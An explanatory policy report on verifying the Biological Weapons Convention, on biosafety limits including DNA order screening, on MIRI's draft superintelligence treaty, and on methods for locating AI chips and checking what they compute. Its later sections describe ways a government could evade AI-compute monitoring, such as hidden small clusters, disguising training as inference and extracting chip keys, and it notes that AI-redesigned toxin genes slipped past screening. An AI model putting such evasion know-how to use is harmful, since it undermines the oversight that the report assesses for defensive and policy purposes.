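After the Soviet revelations, the convention's members tried to add the inspections it lacked. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts examined 21 possible methods of checking compliance, from reading scientific publications to interviewing staff on site. They concluded that no single method would be enough but that several together could strengthen the treaty. In 1994 the members set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, to draft measures for "a legally binding instrument" (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2023). The negotiators moved slowly. In a 1997 draft, even the word "verification" was in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997).

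By spring 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence sites, high-containment laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random, asked for clarification where a declaration looked wrong and investigated alleged violations. The negotiators expected the organisation to need about 250 staff and $30 million a year for roughly 100 visits and inspections.

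On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text, and that redrafting would not change this. His government argued that the protocol would fail to catch violators, because visits to declared sites tell inspectors little about undeclared ones and a violator could remove evidence before an investigation. It also argued that the protocol would harm countries that complied. Foreign inspectors might learn how American biodefence worked, including where it was weak, and might take trade secrets from the American biotechnology industry, the world's largest. The United States also feared that other members would use the protocol to challenge its controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

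Supporters replied that declarations and visits would make a secret programme slower and more likely to leak, though nobody had promised they would always detect one. A cheating government would have to file false declarations, coach its staff and risk a visitor noticing something. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already entered commercial plants under rules that protected trade secrets. Some supporters were irritated that American negotiators criticised the visits as weak after spending years pushing for fewer and weaker ones.

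The United States had a point, since the protocol would probably have missed a small, well-run secret laboratory, and a clean report might then have misled other governments. But its argument would also count against much of the chemical inspection system, which the United States had joined even though a determined cheat could defeat it. The deeper disagreement was about whether an imperfect check is better than none when the inspected country has a great deal to lose from it.

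In December 2001, on the last day of a conference to review the convention, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference then adjourned for a year. The mandate still formally exists, and diplomats are careful to write that their current work does not replace it.

### The working group and the offer of AI verification

Members did not formally discuss verification again for about twenty years. In December 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention in seven areas, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result.

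In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on reckless experiments overseas and said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". But even if a laboratory experiment did cause the pandemic, the convention would not have forbidden that experiment unless it had a hostile purpose.

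The offer still mattered because it came from the US government, which had ended the last attempt. Russia called it "brilliant". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged diplomats to treat it as a political opening and not dwell on its technical weaknesses, but reported that no further action had followed by early December 2025. When the working group met in August 2026, the American delegation questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding.

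AI could help monitor compliance by processing more scientific papers, patents, trade records and satellite images than any human team could. It might detect that an institute has stopped publishing on a virus while buying more animals and air filters. But the visible activity may be the same whether a closed laboratory is developing a vaccine or a weapon, so someone would have to inspect it, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that. Governments might also distrust each other's systems. If an American system flagged a Russian institute, Russia would want to know who had trained the system and on what data, and the Americans might not want to reveal what intelligence they had used.

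The BWC Working Group has been negotiating something far more modest. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group*, in the October 2025 version, recommended creating a new working group to consider inspections, compulsory declarations and investigations of suspected violations. The new group would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. The draft would also raise the convention's permanent staff from four people to seven. By comparison, the IAEA budgeted $164 million for nuclear verification in 2022.

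Delegates have struggled to agree even on this. The December 2025 session ended with about half the text settled, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). At the August 2026 session, delegates spent part of one day discussing whether "biannually" in earlier conference documents meant twice a year or every two years. By the end of that session they had settled 93.5% of the text, counting passages accepted only informally, including nearly all the points that the new verification group would discuss. None of the text is binding until delegates accept all of it.

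The worst dispute was over trade. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others insist on the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. Russia and Iran had raised the most objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

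The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days left to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to reach consensus that week, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If they do, the 2027 review conference can adopt the recommendations, which would give the convention a plan to discuss inspectors.

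### Proposals for a worldwide limit

People who want to stop dangerous biological research worldwide have therefore mostly looked outside the convention. In July 2014 Marc Lipsitch and other scientists formed the Cambridge Working Group, which called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective assessment of the risks. Hundreds of people signed its statement, an appeal to scientists and the agencies that fund them, with no body to check who complied. The American funding pause followed three months later, but no other large funder adopted a similar one. The July 2026 US policy's appeal to other governments also has no body to check compliance.

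Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a "pandemic test-ban treaty" in 2022, named after the ban on nuclear tests. It would forbid experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic, such as tests of how well it spreads between animals. He argues that such a finding is more dangerous than any single sample, because once scientists publish it, anyone with the skill to build the virus from its genome knows which one to build. Opponents reply that disease surveillance needs the same finding. The ban would be harder to verify than a nuclear one, since seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from other continents but nothing comparable detects an animal experiment. Compliance would rest mainly on the funders and journals that already see what virologists are doing.

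The smallpox virus is already under something close to worldwide control. Since the early 1980s, by international agreement, only two places have officially held it, one in the United States and one in Russia. A World Health Organization committee reviews proposed experiments with the live virus, and the organisation's teams regularly inspect both laboratories. This works because there are two known sites, the disease is extinct in nature and both governments consent. However, the Soviet Union secretly made smallpox into a weapon while this arrangement was in place.

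#### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* urged their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one. Proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed building blocks. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment without natural enemies.

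Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Some of its members had been working towards mirror cells but gave up that aim. The group asked funders to refuse support for any project intended to create a mirror organism, unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Funders and universities would check that projects complied.

The main argument since has been about where research should stop. The *Science* group did not want to ban mirror-image molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that mirror organisms are too remote a prospect to justify restricting research into the molecules. Even so, scientists give up far less under an early limit than virologists would under a gain-of-function ban, because no company sells mirror bacteria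 and few careers depend on them.

#### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order genes from companies that make DNA from a typed sequence. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. Screening is meant to stop someone from doing the same with a worse virus. The company compares each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and, if there is a match, checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

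The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of large manufacturers, has voluntarily screened DNA orders since 2009. IBBIS, a foundation in Geneva that grew out of work by NTI, promotes common standards and gives away screening software. In 2024 the US government told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, but Trump's 2025 order called for replacing those rules. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. Under all of these schemes, companies screen the orders and governments check the companies where the law allows it, but no international body does either.

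Researchers at MIT tested the voluntary system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them, according to results made public in 2024. The fragments were harmless separately, and the companies had broken no law. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI tools could redesign the genes for known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team then helped the software's makers close most of the gap. Screening also can't stop a laboratory from mutating a virus it already has, as Fouchier's did. It is still probably the most practical of these proposals, because the number of sellers is limited and each sees the order before the customer gets the DNA.

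### Force against laboratories

None of these proposals provides for military action against a laboratory. A complaint under the convention can go no further than the Security Council, which has a general power to authorise force against threats to international peace. No particular laboratory finding triggers that power, so the Council's members would have to agree that the danger justified using it. Revill expects that the evidence will often fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt and that governments will have to make a political judgement. In the only paper submitted before the August 2026 session, Iran proposed prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

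Governments have nevertheless used force over suspected weapons laboratories. The best-founded case is Al Hakam in Iraq, where bombing proved unnecessary. Iraq confessed to the weapons work, and UN inspectors supervised the site's demolition in 1996 under a ceasefire resolution that required Iraq to give up such weapons.

In August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The United States suspected the factory of making chemical weapons, and acted on intelligence linking it to Osama bin Laden and a soil sample that the CIA said contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory made medicines, and the United States never produced convincing public evidence that it had made anything else.

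One of the stated grounds for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories on trucks. The claim came mainly from a single defector, who had made it up and whom American intelligence officers had never questioned themselves before the war. American troops found two suspicious trailers that spring, and the CIA at first identified them as the laboratories. The following year, the American survey team concluded that the trailers had almost certainly produced hydrogen for weather balloons.

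## The 2025 draft treaty against superintelligence: limits, inspectors and votes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an AI treaty that would restrict training runs based on their size. Inspectors would check even runs far smaller than today's largest before they started. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, restricts experiments based on their purpose and has no inspectors.

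MIRI has published two versions of the draft treaty. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website If Anyone Builds It and accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The second is the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues. Both set the same limits on training, but the book version creates a world agency to administer them, while the November version puts the United States and China in charge.

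An earlier and shorter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed banning the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose. OpenAI would have had to switch off GPT-4, which it released that year and which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. But states would have reported their own hardware, and the draft left the agency that would check them to later negotiations. MIRI's versions let people keep using existing models, and they specify the agency, its inspectors and its voting rules.

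### The limits

Both MIRI versions define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody would want to wait for proof of that, so the drafters added a presumption. Anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. The ban therefore comes down to a few numbers:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are forbidden.
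- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are allowed, but the developer must report them in advance and inspectors may watch them.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is forbidden above 10²³ FLOP.
- Any group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, in one place or networked together, must be in a declared and monitored site.

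The draft treaty has a separate limit on older models because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are free to download, and no treaty could get the copies back. Scher and colleagues think governments could still stop people from substantially improving these models.

The draft treaty limits the computation used to train a model because a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The drafters would have preferred to limit those abilities directly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 also used a numerical limit, capping US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A number leaves less room for dispute than a term like "destabilising", which diplomats can argue about for years.

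If a group of French hospitals wants to train a diagnostic model on patient records using 5 × 10²² FLOP, the November version requires France to send the treaty's technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either can refuse to sign. Once training starts, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. Officials may examine the patient records under supervision, but inspectors may not take any data away.

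The book version is more lenient with the hospitals. They can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline any number of times by giving notice. Both versions also allow exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, and an exempt training run could even exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

### How far the numbers reach

The upper limit is low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the treaty would allow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of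 large warships.

The limit on chips is meant to make the limit on training hard to break in secret. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many, but a well-funded university laboratory might. At full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. No real cluster runs at full speed for that long, but Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming that the chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum rate, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic.

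Somebody with an undeclared but legal cluster could therefore, in about a week, complete a run that requires inspection. A forbidden run would take two years, by which time the result would probably be out of date. The limit on further training of existing models is less well protected. A laboratory could download a powerful model and, on the same cluster, pass the 10²³ FLOP limit in 73 days without owning enough chips to come under monitoring.

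All these times assume that training methods stay as they are. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run with the same result as a 10²⁴ run today would shrink like this:

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
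| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 0.07 |

During the fifth year, the compute needed for the run would drop below 10²² FLOP, and the developer would no longer have to report it. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so at about the same time someone could do the run at home, though it would take two years. After a little over five years, a legal run at the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one from the largest runs of 2026. These figures are extrapolations, and the gains may not carry over fully from large runs to small ones. But even if the gains came half as fast, the limits would not stay effective for the decades the drafters have in mind.

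The drafters chose their limit with the algorithms of August 2025 in mind. If algorithms have kept improving at the same rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP run in December 2026 is already equivalent to a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with those earlier algorithms. That is roughly the size of the run behind DeepSeek-R1, a run the limit would have forbidden.

### Why the treaty also restricts research

Both versions let officials lower the limits every year in response, but if they kept doing so, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. They conclude that the treaty has to slow the improvement itself by forbidding some research.

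They also worry about sudden advances, because one invention can match several years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might get no warning of a similar jump while the treaty was in force. Researchers could also find a quite different way of building AI that needs few chips, which chip monitoring would miss altogether.

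The November version restricts work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many unmonitored places, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. More efficient chips matter partly because they use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. The book version goes further, covering any improvement in the methods behind leading models that makes them more capable or efficient, and all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. In both versions, an international office sorts restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, publish or teach.

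The ban on teaching would stop a professor who worked out a cheaper way to train language models from telling her students about it. She would have to report an accidental discovery to a national agency, which could also penalise her for pursuing it. The closest precedent is American nuclear law. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

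Nuclear secrecy affected a small field that governments largely owned, whereas AI researchers work in companies and universities around the world and have published most of their methods. The drafters reply that few of these researchers are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, but *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to the leading models probably numbers in the hundreds. International officials could interview some of these researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and keep track of where former AI researchers live and work. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

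That might work for a large project, since it would need many specialists and someone would probably talk. As the drafters admit, it would do much less against a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers. The research ban is therefore weakest against the unexpected invention they fear most. Inspectors of biological research have the same trouble with a scientist who needs only a freezer and an incubator.

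They say the ban can be narrow outside AI but may have to be "somewhat broad" within it. The November version exempts work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robotics, provided it does not advance general abilities. But a method that trains a diagnostic model with a tenth of the data may well work for a chatbot too. An official would have to decide whether such research was exempt, much as reviewers under the US pathogen policy have to guess at a study's consequences.

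### Who decides

Somebody has to set the approved techniques, lower the limits and settle disputes about research. Here the two versions differ sharply.

| | Book version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority, with ten members present | Consensus |
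| Appointing or removing the Director-General | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Exemptions for safe uses | Two-thirds majority | Technical body decides, and either government can veto |
| Emergency change after 30 days | Lapses without a majority | Lapses without consensus |
| Amending the main text | No member state may vote against | Consensus of the council |

Like the chemical weapons inspectorate, the book version has an annual conference of all members, a council and a technical staff. Each council member has one vote, with no vetoes. Eight governments could therefore change a training limit even if both the United States and China objected, and six would be enough if only ten council members attended. Both countries have vetoes in the UN Security Council, and it is hard to imagine either accepting less over a technology it considers vital to its power.

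The November version is more realistic about this. Neither government can outvote the other, and each sends its own inspectors and uses its own intelligence as well as the technical body's. But each can also block the other, so if they disagree, the existing rule stays in place, which benefits whichever government prefers it.

Both versions give the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, emergency powers, because the ability to block changes could be dangerous in a field that moves this fast. When waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. If a laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, for example, the Director-General could immediately cut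 the upper limit to 10²³ FLOP. A majority could make that cut permanent under the book version, but under the November version it would expire if either the United States or China refused to approve it, perhaps because one of them expected to gain from the discovery.

Other countries have no vote in the November version, even on amendments, though they may be invited to some council sessions. Scher and colleagues want to require agreement from only a few governments so that the rules can change quickly, but they also need everyone else to join. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped without stopping others. The main inducement to join is access to chips, since sales between members would normally be allowed and sales to outsiders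 would normally be refused. Countries that still declined could face sanctions, and a project anywhere that broke the limits could face military attack as a last resort.

A government leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The drafters wrote these terms with North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind, and they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop the country's nuclear programme.

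### Surveillance, lost benefits and the length of the halt

Critics can fairly object that the treaty would give governments tools for repression. Officials would know where nearly all the powerful chips are, approve what people train on them and keep files on researchers. One of the two governments with a veto is a one-party state. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give perhaps one to ten people more power than any government has ever had. They also note that states already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and carry out surveillance. As safeguards, they suggest keeping the legal powers narrow and sharing control among more than one country.

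That argument is more convincing if superintelligence is coming soon, because a register of chips would then seem a small burden. If superintelligence is decades away, governments would gain surveillance powers now to guard against something that might not happen in the treaty's lifetime. The safeguards are also the least developed part of the proposal. The November version gives researchers no court where they can challenge the technical body's decision that their work is banned.

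The treaty would also delay the benefits of more capable AI, in medicine for example, and hurt the companies and investors who are counting on it. The drafters list these losses, along with the American lead in AI. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify giving up the rest. They point out that nuclear power regulators refuse risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The drafters do not, however, estimate the value of the benefits that the halt would delay. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand, or that better AI would soon save many lives, could accept their reasoning and still oppose the treaty.

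A shorter or later halt would have smaller downsides. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, since nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably safe. Some AI companies hope their models will do much of that safety research, which would shorten the wait. The drafters call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because models weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem and stronger ones may not be trustworthy.

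Scher and colleagues oppose waiting because the treaty controls training much better than it controls use. Once a model exists that can do advanced AI research, inspectors must check what people ask existing models to do as well as limit new training runs. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models were not obviously capable of such research. Models have improved a great deal since, partly through longer reasoning, which a limit on training does not restrict. The drafters foresaw this problem and wrote that the treaty would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon. More than a year later, anyone proposing the same text would have to show that its focus on training still makes sense.

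### Political will and the talks of 2026

The drafters agree with the simplest objection to the treaty, that no government wants it. Scher and colleagues still stated that the political will did not exist in the report's abstract when it was published in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on AI safety and ethics. They expect it to appear if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. In its *Summary*, MIRI adds that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it, and suggests that a crisis or a near miss could change minds.

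MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that each start tracking its own chips. Next, they would open secure lines between senior officials, exchange information on their most powerful systems and warn each other before major training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance.

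President Trump hosted President Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to the term. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

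The channel resembles one item in MIRI's second stage and could be useful, for example, if an AI system from one country damaged computers in the other. But the governments did not announce any exchange of information about their strongest models or any warnings before training runs. They also do not seem to share MIRI's reasons. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi wanted the technology to develop under human control.

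Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited for Guangming Online by Xiong (2026), does not mention that agreement. It reports Xi calling for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

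The promise would not slow the development of AI even if both armies kept it, because it governs who orders an attack. A company could train a model a thousand times larger than today's without breaking the promise. At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

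American chip policy is also at odds with the treaty. Under MIRI's plan, China would be a partner and would normally get approval to buy AI chips as long as inspectors could monitor them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as protection has a strong reason to refuse a treaty that would freeze the race and let its rival buy more chips.

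The objection therefore holds for now. But the talks show that Trump and Xi are willing to discuss AI risks with each other, and the incident channel gives their officials a starting point if opinion changes. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.

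## Finding AI chips and checking what they compute

The United States would accept a limit on AI training only if it could tell whether China was complying, and China would want the same assurance. Three studies examine how each country could check the other.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate AI chips, show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirm that a safety test examined the right model. Scher and Thiergart assumed the cheater would be a government with billions of dollars to spend. They concluded that checking is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments give inspectors a great deal of access. Most of the technology that could replace such access needs years of development.

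In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues sorted the methods into six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The team, most of whom work at the US research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts. They think that states could eventually check compliance with confidence, but that a cheat could probably get round the first three layers, which are technical, until research advances substantially.

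In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and asked how small a site could become before each method failed. They found that inspectors could probably control the chips they know about. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as training needs less computation.

### Locating the chips that already exist

The November version of the draft treaty would first require each government, within 120 days, to find every cluster above the treaty's size limit, bring it into a declared site and register the location, type and number of its chips. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction. Inspectors would visit the sites to check that the listed chips were there. Scher and Thiergart think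 governments could do this with current technology, although millions of AI chips are already in use and nobody has kept a central record of them.

A government that wanted to cheat would leave some chips off the register, so other governments would look for them independently, starting with sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is still worryingly high.

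Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large data centres. Governments have stronger tools, since they can order owners to report their chips, interview the technicians who build data centres, and send police to investigate suspected concealment. These tools work much better against a company than against a government that is hiding chips itself, because that government controls the police.

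Satellites can search without anyone's permission, and what gives a data centre away is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has to get rid of nearly all of it as heat. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but it needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Smaller sites look more ordinary:

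| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | What a satellite might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a surprisingly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |

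The last column assumes the chips run at full 16-bit speed, which real clusters don't. Even so, a site too small to recognise from above could exceed the draft treaty's limit on a training run within weeks or months.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single open-source project. The project's software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues also think data centres can be detected comfortably down to around 10,000 chips. They say it is unclear whether those with 1,000 could be detected, and they expect real difficulty below 100.

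Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters and paper mills also run around the clock, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. A site may also generate its own power, and a foreign utility would have to agree to share its records. Intercepted communications are of limited help, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be placed nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

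The remaining way to find a secret data centre is through the people who build it, install the chips and repair them, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that puts a data centre under water to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to build one, so the government would rely on a contractor that foreign intelligence agencies could already be watching.

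### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these firms could register each chip when it is made and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to a declared data centre.

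Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. The draft treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, and its council could cap annual chip production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today, since nobody can secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips. China's growing domestic industry complicates this, because it would put much of the supply chain inside one of the two countries that most need to be checked.

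In future, chips might help to prove where they are. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect a working system to take two to four years, and doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from a capable government.

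Baker and colleagues give good reasons for that doubt. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. A flaw built into the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A cheaper option is for inspectors to seal existing chips in a tamper-proof box with a second, simpler processor that monitors them, though they can do this only for chips they have found. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the box would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

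Tracking would not cover chips that a smuggler or a government had hidden before tracking began. The hidden chips would lose value with age, since data centres typically replace AI chips after a few years, but better algorithms would offset some of that loss.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Running a finished model to answer questions, called inference, uses the same basic arithmetic as training and often the same hardware. An inspector who reads the code can tell the two apart today, but the code and the model may be among the owner's most valuable secrets. If the owner refuses access, the draft treaty would have the chips switched off until inspectors have another way to check.

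Inspectors could instead limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, groups of chips process different pieces of data and must constantly exchange corrections to all of the model's parameters, whereas a model answering questions needs to send only text in and out. Inspectors could divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between them. They would use cameras and visits to confirm that nobody had added a cable. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods because it needs no access to code and mostly uses existing equipment. But it would hinder some legitimate work, especially with images and video.

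However, pods of that size would not be enough to enforce the draft treaty's limit. At full 16-bit speed, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 91 days without communicating with another pod. Pods of 16 would need two years, but they would be too small to generate answers from large models efficiently, which takes dozens of chips or more. Inspectors would have to combine pods with another method.

Inspectors could measure how much power the chips use and how much data they exchange. These measurements are unreliable by themselves, because an operator could disguise training as ordinary use by training more slowly. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors brief access to the code while the site runs its usual models. Inspectors would take readings during that time and ask to see the code again if later readings differed.

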